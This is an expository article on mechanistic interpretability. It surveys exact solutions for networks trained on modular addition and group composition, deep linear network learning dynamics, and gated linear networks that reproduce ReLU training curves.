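# Exact and near-exact mechanistic descriptions of neural networks beyond symmetric toy tasks

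## What an exact description of a network is, and how symmetry makes one possible

A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of simple steps called layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function, such as squaring, to each sum. A neuron is the unit that forms one such sum, and the neurons' values on a particular input are the network's activations. The weights start out random, and a training procedure, usually some version of gradient descent, adjusts them in small steps until the outputs match the right answers on a set of examples.

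Training a neural network does not produce an explanation of how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse engineer one by studying the network's weights and activations and stating, in terms a person can follow, the procedure it carries out. The procedure matters because it determines what the network does on unfamiliar inputs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, points out that two networks can fit their training data equally well and still behave differently on other inputs, depending on which algorithm training found.

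Most mechanistic descriptions of neural networks cover only one behaviour or hold only approximately. For a few small networks, though, researchers have written down a formula that gives every weight. Almost all of these networks learned highly symmetric algebraic tasks, especially modular addition, whereas tasks such as predicting text have no obvious symmetry. So it matters a lot whether exact understanding depends on symmetry or symmetric tasks were just the easy place to start.

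### Modular addition, worked through

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed modulus p, and keeping the remainder. With p = 5, the numbers run from 0 to 4, 3 + 4 makes 2, and the whole task is a table with 25 entries. Researchers began studying it because networks trained on part of the table often show grokking, which means they fit the training examples, keep getting the held-out ones wrong for a long time, and then rather suddenly get those right.

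Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave a closed form for a network that does the task, meaning a finite formula in standard functions. The network has one layer of neurons that square their input. For p = 5 it receives ten numbers, five for each number to be added, with a 1 marking the number's position and 0 everywhere else. It has five outputs, one per possible answer, and the largest output is its answer. Every neuron has a frequency k and three phases, and its weights are

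- from the first number n: cos(2πkn/p + φ₁)
- from the second number m: cos(2πkm/p + φ₂)
- to the answer q: cos(2πkq/p + φ₃)

with the condition that φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. That is the entire description. At frequency 1 and phase 0, the weights for the numbers 0 to 4 are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, the horizontal positions of five evenly spaced points on a circle.

To see why it works, follow one pair of inputs through. The 1s and 0s at the input pick out one weight for n and one for m, so the neuron receives the sum of two cosines. Write A for the angle inside the first cosine and B for the angle inside the second. Squaring gives

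(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The term cos(A + B), which contains n + m, appears only because the neuron squares its input. The output weight then multiplies the neuron's output by a third cosine, and the product of two cosines is a sum of cosines. One term in that sum is ½cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃). The phase condition cancels the phases and leaves ½cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p), which is largest when q is the correct sum.

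All the other terms keep some leftover phase, such as φ₁ − φ₂ or 2φ₁. In a single neuron they do real damage. Take frequency 1, all phases zero, and the inputs 3 and 4. The neuron receives −0.81 + 0.31 = −0.5 and squares it to 0.25, and after the output weights the answer 0 gets the highest score while the correct answer, 2, ties for the lowest. But neurons with different phases make different errors. Summed over many of them, the leftover terms cancel and the wanted terms add up. For the inputs 3 and 4, the wanted waves at the two available frequencies are these (with the common factor ½ left out):

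| Answer q | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Both waves peak at the correct answer, and everywhere else they partly cancel to the same value.

Gromov drew the phases at random, so the cancellation is imperfect at any finite width, though it improves as neurons are added. Choosing the phases better makes the cancellation perfect. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) constructs a network of 4(p − 1) such neurons, 16 for p = 5, in which the correct output exceeds every wrong one by the same amount on every pair of inputs.

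The formula is exact for an idealised network, but for the networks that people commonly train it is already an approximation, though a very good one. Gromov trained networks by plain gradient descent and by AdamW, a common refinement of it, and found periodic weights whose phases approximately satisfied the condition, with some noise remaining at the end of training. The trained networks also needed fewer neurons than the random-phase formula to reach perfect accuracy, since training can tune the phases against one another. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained 512 neurons on the full table for modulus 23, replacing squaring with the more usual ReLU function (which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero). The cosine curves they fitted to the weights matched them almost exactly. At modulus 71, Morwani and colleagues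 measured the share of each neuron's weight pattern that sits in its strongest frequency. This share was almost exactly 1 in squaring networks trained with a suitable penalty on large weights, but only about 0.9 in ReLU networks trained with an ordinary one.

Gromov extended the formula from addition to any task of the form f₁(n) + f₂(m) mod p, and *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extended it to sums of several numbers. Gromov had no formula for modular multiplication, although networks learn it, and networks trained on n³ + nm² + m never exceeded 1 per cent accuracy on held-out data.

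### Why symmetry produces the formula

A group symmetry is a set of reversible transformations, closed under composition, that leaves a task unchanged. In modular addition, for example, a correct sum stays correct when the first number and the answer both increase by 1. So for a fixed second number m, the relation between the first number n and the answer q depends only on the difference q − n.

Matrices of that kind have a remarkable property. Suppose the entry in row i and column j is c(i − j), where differences wrap around at p and the values of c are any numbers at all. Apply the matrix to a wave w(j) = e^(2πikj/p), which packs a cosine and a sine of frequency k into one complex number. Row i of the result is the sum over j of c(i − j)w(j). Setting d = i − j and using w(i − d) = w(i)w(−d) turns this into

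w(i) × (sum over d of c(d)w(−d)).

The bracket does not depend on i, so the wave keeps its shape and is only scaled by a constant. The waves therefore diagonalise the matrix, which means that in terms of waves, its p² interacting entries become p separate multiplications. The symmetry alone fixes the wave patterns, and the values of c affect only the scaling constants.

Modular addition with p = 5 is a stack of five such matrices, one for each value of m, and the matrix for m shifts its input by m places. The same waves diagonalise all five. The shift by m scales each wave w by w(−m), which is a wave in m of the same frequency, so one frequency can serve for both inputs and the output.

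So far this explains why waves are convenient for a mathematician. Training also has to prefer them, and here Morwani and colleagues supplied the argument. They studied the network with the largest margin, that is, the largest gap between the correct output and the best wrong one on the hardest input, for a fixed overall size of the weights. The margin is relevant to training because, with a vanishingly small penalty on the size of the weights, the best solutions approach the largest possible margin. For a single squaring neuron, the average gap between the right output and the wrong ones works out as a constant times

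sum over frequencies j of û(j) · v̂(j) · ŵ(−j),

where û, v̂ and ŵ are the amounts of each frequency in the neuron's three sets of weights. Each frequency contributes by itself, with no cross terms, and that separation is the symmetry at work. Since each contribution is a product of three amounts while the size limit applies to their squares, splitting is wasteful. A neuron that divides its budget evenly between two frequencies gets 2 × (1/√2)³, or about 0.71 of what it would get from one. The best neuron therefore uses a single frequency. Their theorem states that any squaring network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons that reaches the maximum margin on the full table consists of single-frequency cosines with matching phases, and that every frequency appears in it somewhere.

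This establishes which solution is best in a particular sense, but not how gradient descent reaches it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that training need not discover Fourier waves just because they can represent modular addition, and that an analysis that starts by breaking the weights into waves assumes part of the answer. He and colleagues studied the training dynamics for modular addition and showed that frequencies compete within each neuron. The frequency that starts out strongest and with its phases closest to matching grows fastest and ends up dominating the neuron. Which frequency a neuron adopts therefore depends largely on its random starting weights, but the wave shape does not.

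### From clocks to other groups

Clock arithmetic is a simple example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the same set. The rule must be associative, one element must leave all the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. A group is Abelian if the order of combination makes no difference, as with addition. There are six ways to pick up an equilateral triangle and set it back on its own outline, three rotations and three flips. They form a group that is not Abelian, because a rotation followed by a flip can give a different result from the same flip followed by the same rotation.

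For groups in general, irreducible representations, or irreps, play the role that Fourier waves play on a clock. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices, and it is irreducible when it does not break up into smaller representations. On a clock, each irrep assigns a single complex number to each element, and the irreps are exactly the Fourier waves. The triangle group has three irreps. The first assigns 1 to every element, the second assigns 1 to rotations and −1 to flips, and the third assigns to each element the two-by-two matrix that rotates or reflects the plane. The squares of the matrix sizes add up to the number of elements, 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, as they do for every finite group.

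The diagonalisation only partly carries over to the triangle group. If each entry of a six-by-six matrix depends only on the group element that takes the row's element to the column's, a fixed change of basis splits the matrix into two single numbers and a two-by-two block that appears twice. Symmetry determines the sizes of the blocks but not the entries inside the larger ones, so a formula for the weights also needs some fact about the entries that training produces.

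*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves such a fact for a network that receives two elements of a finite group and has to output their combination. For almost every random start, each neuron's weights lose their components on all but one irrep and its complex conjugate. Within that irrep, the coefficients of each set of weights form a matrix that becomes rank one, meaning that one column and one row determine it. The three matrices of a neuron also align, so that each is proportional to a product of the other two. On a clock, where the matrices are single numbers, this alignment reduces to the rule φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃.

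In the proof, training changes each neuron's weights to increase a quantity. Written in terms of irreps, this quantity is a sum with one term per irrep and, again, no cross terms between irreps. The proof then classifies all the points where the increase could stop. Some attract only a set of starting weights that has probability zero, and others are saddles, which training from a random start almost surely escapes. The only remaining points have one irrep and rank-one matrices.

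The assumptions are considerable:

- The neurons square their inputs, and the network trains on the complete table, so the theorem does not bear on grokking or on generalisation to unseen pairs.
- Training runs in two stages. In the first, the overall scale of each neuron stays fixed at a small value while its weights move on a sphere, in continuous time; in the second, the weights freeze and only the scale grows.
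- The convergence result concerns a simplified loss, accurate while the outputs are small. The authors bound the distance between the simplified and the true training path, but only over a fixed stretch of time, and the bound grows exponentially with its length. The theorem itself describes the limit of infinite time.

The theorem also does not guarantee correct answers for every group. He and his colleagues proved that accuracy is perfect for Abelian groups with an odd number of elements, in the limit of many neurons. For a non-Abelian case, they relied on an experiment with a group of 21 elements, in which accuracy reached 100 per cent and the weights took the predicted shape.

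Even in the proved case, the network's outputs contain more than the sum. Under the proof's assumption that both inputs have the same weights, the leftover phase φ₁ − φ₂ is zero and two of the unwanted terms survive. For 3 and 4 on the clock of five, the correct answer 2 scores two units above the background, but 1 and 3 score one unit each, because 3 + 3 makes 1 and 4 + 4 makes 3. The correct answer still scores highest, so "computing the sum" accurately describes the network's answers but not its full set of output scores.

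Theory has not settled which irreps a network learns for groups in general. In the experiments, networks learned the larger irreps more often, although the smaller ones can reach higher values of the quantity being maximized. He and colleagues attribute this to larger irreps holding more of the random initial weight. Levine lists the distribution of learned irreps, under a more ordinary training set-up, among the open problems for mathematicians. Levine also distinguishes the theorem that the group algorithm gives correct answers from the empirical finding that ordinary trained networks contain it.

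### What "exact" can mean

Gromov's formula and the group-composition theorem exactly describe different things, and neither exactly describes a ReLU network as training produces it. Claims about exact understanding tend to mix up at least five meanings of "exact".

Gromov gave a closed form for the weights, a formula that computes every weight from the modulus, the frequencies and the phases. A closed form for the training path would go further and give the weights at each moment of training from their starting values. The group-composition theorem establishes only where the path ends and, for some Abelian groups and special starting values, how fast it gets there.

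An exact rewriting changes the form of a network's computation without changing any output. For example, the only nonlinearity in Gromov's architecture is squaring, so each output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. Multiplying out the weights gives the coefficient of every pair. For p = 5, these coefficients form five ten-by-ten matrices, one for each output. This rewriting holds for any weights, trained or random. Some rewritings also require a standard numerical step, such as a singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into independent input-output directions, called modes, each with its own strength. A formula is exact up to a decomposition if it holds for any data once such a step is done.

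A proved bound is a theorem that some property of a particular network, such as its accuracy, is no worse than a stated figure. The guarantee is certain even if the figure is pessimistic, and researchers have proved such bounds for modular addition networks. A mechanistic estimate deduces a network's average behaviour from its weights instead of inferring it from sample runs, and anyone can measure its error by comparing it with what the network does. More broadly, a near-exact description is shorter than the network, and its remaining error is stated and measured. If the part of the weights that it leaves out shows no pattern to exploit, that part is structureless noise.

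The words "shorter than the network" matter because a network's list of weights is already an exact description of it, yet explains nothing. A formula for the weights can also explain nothing. Morwani and colleagues gave a recipe for a network of squaring neurons that reproduces any table of answers, however arbitrary. It uses two neurons for each pair of inputs (a, b). One squares the sum of two signals, "the first number is a" and "the second number is b", and the other squares their difference. Subtracting the second square from the first and dividing by four gives 1 for that pair and 0 for every other. At modulus 97 this takes 18,818 neurons. The resulting network is a lookup table, even though every weight has a closed form and every answer is right.

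Gromov's formula is useful because it is short. At modulus 97, it replaces each neuron's 291 weights with a frequency and two free phases. An explanation has to be shorter than what it explains, so an exact description should be judged by how much of the network it accounts for per line of text.

### The argument from symmetry

The cases so far suggest a pessimistic argument about how far exact understanding can go:

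1. The known closed forms for trained networks come from group symmetry in the task.
2. Real tasks, such as predicting text, lack that symmetry.
3. Nothing else yields comparable exactness.

If all three premises hold, exact understanding will not extend to real tasks.

There is good evidence that some structure is necessary. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, compared addition with other Latin squares, which are tables where every symbol appears once in each row and column. Every group's table is a Latin square. They considered the networks of smallest total weight that fit a random part of a table. For every Abelian group, even the worst of these networks gets nearly all the remaining entries right once the table is large enough. For a Latin square drawn at random, the probability that any given learning method, neural or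 otherwise, reaches a fixed accuracy on the unseen entries shrinks to zero as the table grows.

Their proof of the negative half uses only counting, and the same count limits how short a description can be. Nearly all Latin squares of order 97 take about 35,000 bits or more to specify, even with a formula, because there are far more squares than there are much shorter formulas. A network that correctly stored a typical square could therefore have no explanation much shorter than that.

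This only partly supports the first premise. Random tables have no structure, so their failure shows that a compact description needs regularity, and group symmetry is one kind of regularity. The premise also describes which cases researchers have solved so far, and they chose modular addition partly because it looked solvable.

The second premise can be hard to check, because a task's symmetry isn't always visible. Gu and colleagues took the addition table at modulus 97 and shuffled its rows, columns and symbols at random. Written as a polynomial, one shuffled table has 9,118 terms and looks like a random Latin square. Yet all 30 networks they trained on shuffled tables generalised, with a median held-out accuracy of 100 per cent, while 24 networks trained on random squares ended below 0.14 per cent. A network of this kind has a separate set of weights for each symbol, so shuffling the symbols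 only changes the order of those sets. Gromov's formula also still works if a lookup from each symbol to its hidden number is placed inside the cosine. The three lookups take about 1,500 bits, compared with the 35,000 for a typical Latin square.

Multiplication is a more natural example of addition with the numbers relabelled. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, which covers every number except 0, so multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents modulo 4. Apart from the row and column for zero, the multiplication table for which Gromov had no formula is therefore a relabelled addition table, and the same holds for every prime modulus.

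Symmetry can also be partial. Gu and colleagues built tables of 64 symbols by combining a two-element group with a random Latin square of order 32. Networks trained on 30 per cent of the entries correctly predicted the group part of the answer more than 98 per cent of the time, but their accuracy on the full answer was no better than chance. Someone who checked only the full answers would have missed the structure the networks had learned. Whether real data contain hidden or partial symmetry of this sort is an empirical question, and researchers have found some in the statistics of text.

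The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that nothing else works. The first two premises concern what has worked and where it applies, and don't establish a limit without the third. A single counterexample would refute the third premise, but what counts as one depends on the meaning of "exact". If an exact rewriting is enough, the squaring network is already a counterexample, because its outputs can be expanded into polynomials for any weights. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that a list of coefficients is not an explanation, and ask for a more compact formula that also holds for data without symmetry. Deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them, are the oldest candidate for such a counterexample.

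## Deep linear networks, where exact solutions need no symmetry

A deep linear network with two layers multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ to get the values of its hidden neurons, then multiplies those by a matrix W₂ to get the output, W₂W₁x. The single matrix W₂W₁ would give the same output, so the extra layer doesn't let the network compute anything new. It does change how the network learns, because each layer's training update depends on the current weights of the other. The equations for training are therefore nonlinear, and most nonlinear equations have no exact solution.

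In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived a formula that gives the state of a deep linear network at every moment of training. The formula requires suitable starting weights but no symmetry in the data.

### Splitting the training into modes

Suppose training minimises the squared error in steps so small that the weights change smoothly over time, a limit called gradient flow. The data then affect the weights only through two tables of sums over the training examples. The table C = Σ yxᵀ records how strongly each output goes with each input, and Q = Σ xxᵀ records how strongly the inputs go with one another. The equations are

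τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁Q)

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁Q)W₁ᵀ

where ᵀ exchanges a matrix's rows and columns and τ sets the unit of time. The bracket measures what the network still gets wrong, and each layer changes according to that error as it looks through the other layer.

Saxe and colleagues assumed whitened inputs, meaning inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so that Q is the identity matrix and drops out. They then took the singular value decomposition of C:

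C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a mode. It pairs a pattern of inputs v with a pattern of outputs u, and its strength s measures how firmly the data link the two. The input patterns are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output patterns. To describe the weights in terms of these patterns, write W₁ = RB₁Vᵀ and W₂ = UB₂Rᵀ, where V and U have the patterns as their columns and R is any rotation of the hidden neurons. The rotations then cancel, which leaves

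τ dB₁/dt = B₂ᵀ(S − B₂B₁)

τ dB₂/dt = (S − B₂B₁)B₁ᵀ

The matrix S is diagonal, with the strengths on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If B₁ and B₂ start out diagonal too, everything on the right-hand side is diagonal, so they stay that way. Each mode then has its own direction among the hidden neurons and never interferes with the others. All that remains for each mode is a problem with two unknowns, its weight b₁ in the first layer and its weight b₂ in the second:

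τ db₁/dt = b₂(s − b₁b₂)

τ db₂/dt = b₁(s − b₁b₂)

The network's own strength on the mode is the product a = b₁b₂. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (b₁² + b₂²)(s − a). If the two weights start equal they remain equal, so b₁² + b₂² is 2a and

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population growing towards a limit. Its solution is

a(t) = sE / (E − 1 + s/a₀), with E = exp(2st/τ),

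where a₀ is the starting strength. While a is small, its growth is proportional to its own size, so learning begins slowly, speeds up, and levels off as a approaches s.

For example, with τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength s reaches a = s/2 at t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s). Modes of strength 3 and 1 therefore reach half strength at about t = 1.33 and t = 3.45, respectively.

| Time t | Mode of strength 3 | Mode of strength 1 |
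|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 |

At t = 2 the strong mode is nearly complete and the weak one has barely started, so the error drops, levels off, and drops again. Nonlinear networks often show such plateaus too. The effect comes from depth, since a single-layer linear network obeys τ da/dt = s − a, and both modes reach half strength at t = 0.69 when they start near zero. With L layers, and each mode equally strong in every layer, the equation becomes τ da/dt = L·a^(2 − 2/L)·(s − a), which has an exact but more complicated solution for every whole number L.

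### Where symmetry comes in

This derivation does not require C to have a symmetry, because every matrix has a singular value decomposition. Standard software computes it to any practical accuracy. In the terms used earlier, the solution is exact up to a decomposition. Symmetry helps only in writing the decomposition itself as a formula.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), by the same three researchers, applies the solution to data with a recognisable structure. In its simplest example, a network receives the name of a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose and must output its features. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one feature of its own, such as flying for the canary. Each item therefore has three features, two of which it shares with the other member of its kingdom and one with each member of the other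 kingdom.

Those numbers don't change if we swap the canary with the salmon, or the two animals with the two plants. This symmetry fixes the input patterns as (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1). We can then calculate each pattern's squared strength from the same numbers. For the pattern that separates animals from plants, it is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3.

If the canary gains an extra feature, singing, it is no longer interchangeable with the salmon, and three of the squared strengths become the roots of x³ − 12x² + 39x − 34 = 0. The patterns also shift slightly, so the table's descriptions become approximate. The learning curves still follow the same function, with new values of s (again τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001).

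| What the mode captures | Strength | Half strength at | Strength if the canary sings | Half strength at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the items have in common | 2.65 | 1.49 | 2.70 | 1.46 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.15 | 1.82 | 2.07 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.45 | 1.19 | 2.98 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.45 | 1 | 3.45 |

In both cases the network learns broad distinctions before fine ones. A cubic can be solved with arithmetic and roots, but larger tables without symmetry usually give a polynomial of degree five or more, for which no general formula of that kind exists. A computer then has to find the strengths numerically, and the rest of the solution stays the same.

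In ring-shaped data, by contrast, symmetry determines the modes. If items sit on a ring and their similarity depends only on the distance between them, the table of similarities has the form c(i − j) that appeared in modular addition, and its modes are Fourier waves. For example, with five items and five features, each feature belonging to two neighbouring items, the mode strengths are 2, 1.62, 1.62, 0.62 and 0.62. The network learns the slowly varying waves first. The waves that explain modular addition are therefore a special case of modes, and other data have modes of other shapes. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in language models, are close to the modes of a table of word statistics.

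The network's architecture has symmetries that hold for any data. Rotating the hidden neurons leaves its output unchanged, as does doubling a mode's weight in one layer while halving it in the other. Saxe and colleagues used the second symmetry to show that b₁² − b₂² stays constant during training. The data also have trivial symmetries, since reversing the sign of both patterns in a mode leaves C unchanged. Finding these requires computing the decomposition, so they offer no shortcut.

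A more serious reservation is that an exact solution without symmetry isn't necessarily short. In one simulation, Saxe and colleagues used 32 input patterns, 32 hidden neurons and 1,000 output features, which makes 33,024 weights with one input neuron per pattern. The table C has 32,000 entries, and for data with no special structure, its modes take just as many numbers to write down. The solution does shorten the description of training, because it replaces 33,024 interacting weight curves with 32 separate curves of a known shape. The description of the final function gets shorter only if the modes follow a formula, as on the ring, or if a few of them account for most of the total strength.

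The second possibility gives a near-exact description with a known remainder. In the original four-item example, the squared strengths of the modes add up to 7 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 12, so a description that keeps only the two strongest modes misses exactly one sixth of the total. A network with too few hidden neurons also loses the weaker modes, because the only stable end point of its training keeps the strongest ones.

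### Which assumptions later work removed

The derivation used squared error, whitened inputs and small starting weights that line up with the data. With squared error, the network's error enters the equations in the simplest possible way. The extensions described here all keep squared error, although language models train on a different loss.

Alignment looks like the least realistic of these conditions. Starting with diagonal B₁ and B₂ requires computing the decomposition first and setting the weights to match it. In practice, training starts from random weights, whose modes interfere with one another. Saxe and colleagues simulated this case and found that the learning curves stayed close to the formula, with some delay. Even a nonlinear tanh network roughly followed the curves on the same data, though Saxe and colleagues expected that to depend on the problem.

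Exact solutions don't require the initial weights to align with the data if the two layers are balanced, meaning that W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, so the layers match in size along every direction among the hidden neurons. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) traces this initialization to work by Fukumizu in 1998. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) extends it to initial weights where W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ equals λ times the identity matrix. Here λ measures how much larger the second layer is than the first, and it stays constant throughout training. The paper gives an exact formula for the network's function and for the similarities between its internal representations. The formula still assumes whitened inputs, and it requires as many hidden neurons as there are in the smaller of the input and output layers.

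A single aligned mode is enough to see what λ does. Since b₂² − b₁² = λ, the equation for the mode's strength becomes

τ da/dt = √(λ² + 4a²) · (s − a).

When λ = 0, this gives the S-curve again. When |λ| is very large, the square root is nearly constant, and every mode approaches its final strength at the same rate, without a plateau. Researchers call learning rich when the hidden neurons reorganise around the task, and lazy when the network fits the data but its internal representation hardly changes. Varying λ moves a linear network continuously between these two regimes.

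This matters for anyone trying to explain a network from its weights. For the earlier modes of strength 3 and 1, training with λ = 0 ends with squared weights of 3 and 1 in both layers. With λ = 8, they are 1 and 0.12 in the first layer but 9 and 8.12 in the second. The network computes the same function in both cases, but with λ = 8 the second layer scales the two modes almost equally. The starting weights therefore determine where in the network the structure sits, which can't be inferred from an exact description of the function alone.

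Dominé and colleagues also showed that ordinary random initializations approach the λ condition as the layers widen. That result holds entry by entry, so many small deviations can still add up in a large matrix. The 2013 paper observed that the singular values of a random matrix stay widely spread however large the matrix gets. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* reports explicit solutions from generic random initializations, with no balance condition, for a family of models that includes the two-layer linear network.

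The whitening assumption is harder to drop. Without it, both C and Q matter, and the two matrices usually don't share modes, so patterns that simplify C leave Q full of cross terms. The 2013 solution still works if the inputs vary along the same patterns that the task uses. This is automatic when a network learns to reproduce its input, and Saxe and colleagues found it roughly true of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Otherwise, as *Compressive Sensing* (2026) points out, the network's patterns rotate during training while their strengths change. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) describes exact formulas for the weights as generally unobtainable, even for linear networks.

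In modular addition, symmetry solved this problem because the same waves diagonalised all five shift matrices. So symmetry isn't necessary for simplifying one matrix, but it becomes valuable when there are several. Whitening avoids the problem here by turning one of the two matrices into the identity. It is a common preprocessing step that works on almost any data, though the solution then describes a network trained on the processed inputs. With enough hidden neurons, training ends at the least-squares fit to the data whether or not the data are whitened, so only the path of training depends on whitening.

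Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, set aside the path and solved for the best weights directly. They allowed inputs with any correlations and any number of layers, and they added two things that practical training often includes. One is weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the other is noise that multiplies each hidden neuron's value by a random factor, as the common technique of dropout does. For one hidden layer of d neurons and the same penalty γ on both layers, every best solution has the form

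- output weight of each neuron: ±b
- input weights of each neuron: ±b (b²(σ² + d)K + γI)⁻¹m

where m is the average of the input times the target, K is the table of average input correlations, σ² is the variance of the noise, and each neuron uses the same sign in both places. All the hidden neurons do the same thing, because noise makes it wasteful to rely on any one of them. Suppose four neurons learn to copy a single input of variance 1, with σ² = 1 and γ = 0.1. Then every weight has size 0.42 and the network computes 0.72x instead of x. If γ is at least as large as the length of m, the best weights are all zero.

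This is a closed form except for the number b, which solves a polynomial equation whose roots usually have no formula. It also applies only to networks with one output. With many outputs the problem would again involve modes, and Ziyin and colleagues left open whether an exact solution exists.

### Gates that make linear networks nonlinear

Even with every assumption removed, a linear network could compute only linear functions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) defends linear networks as a minimal model that keeps many hallmark behaviours of deep learning, and similar methods work for attention without its usual nonlinear step. But a defender of the argument from symmetry can reply that exact solutions are easy to find when the function is simple. To count against the argument, an exact account would have to describe a network whose outputs no single matrix could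 produce.

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, took a step in that direction with gated deep linear networks. These have linear layers and gates, which are numbers that multiply a layer's values or the signal along a connection. A gate of 1 lets the signal through and a gate of 0 blocks it. The network is linear for any one example, but different examples can use different parts of it, so the function as a whole can be nonlinear. A ReLU neuron also multiplies its input by a gate, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, but the neuron's own weights control that gate. Saxe and colleagues specified every gate in advance, as part of the data set.

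That choice keeps the mathematics solvable, because the gates appear in the training equations only inside the tables of correlations. Each pathway from input to output therefore behaves like a linear network with its own tables, built from the examples that reach it. If all these tables share their modes, the equations again split into one small system per mode. A layer that belongs to many pathways receives more updates and learns faster.

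The simplest test is XOR, a task that no linear network can do. Each input is a pair of numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the answer is 1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Saxe and colleagues used four pathways, each open for one of the four examples, and solved the equations for training exactly. The error curve from this solution closely matched those of ordinary ReLU networks with 128 hidden neurons and small random starting weights.

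Four pathways for four examples amount to a lookup table, so XOR is a poor test of compact explanation. A better test is the routing task in the same paper, where a network with seven groups of inputs and seven groups of outputs must carry information from the active input group to the output group the gates select. That makes 49 routes, all with the same underlying task. The gates open the relevant first and last layers, and every route passes through a shared middle layer. For each mode of the data, the whole training process reduces to an equation in one unknown. This equation matched simulations exactly when the starting weights were aligned, and approximately when they were small and random. After training on 28 of the routes, the network also handled the other 21 perfectly, because it had learned to map every input group to the same internal representation.

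The groups in this task are interchangeable, and the equation relies on that symmetry by treating all seven input layers alike. The data inside each group need no symmetry beyond the usual condition on input correlations. Saxe and colleagues also trained gated networks on rotated and permuted images, with 10,000 routes for MNIST and 1,600 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Performance on unseen routes became nearly perfect once training covered about 40 per cent of all routes, as in the theory. This supports the qualitative prediction but doesn't test the exact curves.

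### Matching ReLU networks

*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) asks when a gated linear network can replace a ReLU network, which determines its own gates. The two must give the same output on every training example throughout training. Such a match always exists, because one can copy each ReLU neuron's on-off pattern into a gate. This copy explains nothing because it has as many parts as the original, so the aim is to find a match with only a few distinct patterns.

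They began with a version of XOR that has a third input, of size Δ, whose sign gives the answer. A network can solve this task with two pathways, one for each answer, that rely on the third input, or with four pathways that treat each example separately. The strength of the leading mode is Δ/2 for two pathways and √(1/8 + Δ²/16) for four, and a larger strength means faster learning. The two strengths are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82.

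ReLU networks behaved like whichever gated network was faster. At Δ = 0.5, the strengths are 0.25 and 0.375, so the four-pathway network is faster, even though a straight boundary would separate the answers. The calculation predicts the behavior of a nonlinear network without looking at its weights, but the task is tiny and the calculation relies on the examples being mirror images of one another.

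In their main task, the network receives an item and one of three contexts and has to output the item's properties. Some properties hold in every context, and others apply in only one. The gated network that matched the ReLU network had one pathway that is always open and three that are each open in two of the three contexts. The two networks' error curves agreed closely, and so did their outputs at several points during training. A gated network with one pathway per context did not fit. The ReLU network has a definite modular structure, even though none of its neurons responded to just one context.

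Jarvis and colleagues also argued that no other set of gates would reproduce the error curve, apart from trivial relabellings. They ruled out most alternatives by proving that pathways with less data learn more slowly. They decided between the last two candidates by simulating both, so that step depends on a numerical comparison for this data set.

For the main task, where the properties have a different structure in each context, the method gives a reduced set of equations. Jarvis and colleagues obtained complete formulas for three, four and five contexts by introducing symmetry, repeating the same structure in each context. The resulting curves matched the simulations. With C contexts, the network used one common pathway and C others, each open in all contexts but one.

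Adding a second hidden layer weakened the match. The modes lined up with the data at different times in different runs, which violates an assumption of the theory. The typical error curves still agreed across 100 runs of each network, and the outputs matched on the plateaus, but no single formula described every run.

### Who finds the gates

In the 2022 work, the researchers supplied the gates by hand. For the ReLU networks, Jarvis and colleagues found the gates by studying the task and the trained networks, and they also tried an automatic method. This method trains the ReLU network several times, records at intervals which neurons are active on which examples, and groups neurons with similar patterns. With four groups, it recovered the right gates on the three-context task. The user has to choose the number of groups but can check that choice by measuring the error of the resulting gated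 network. In this case, using more than four groups did not reduce the error much.

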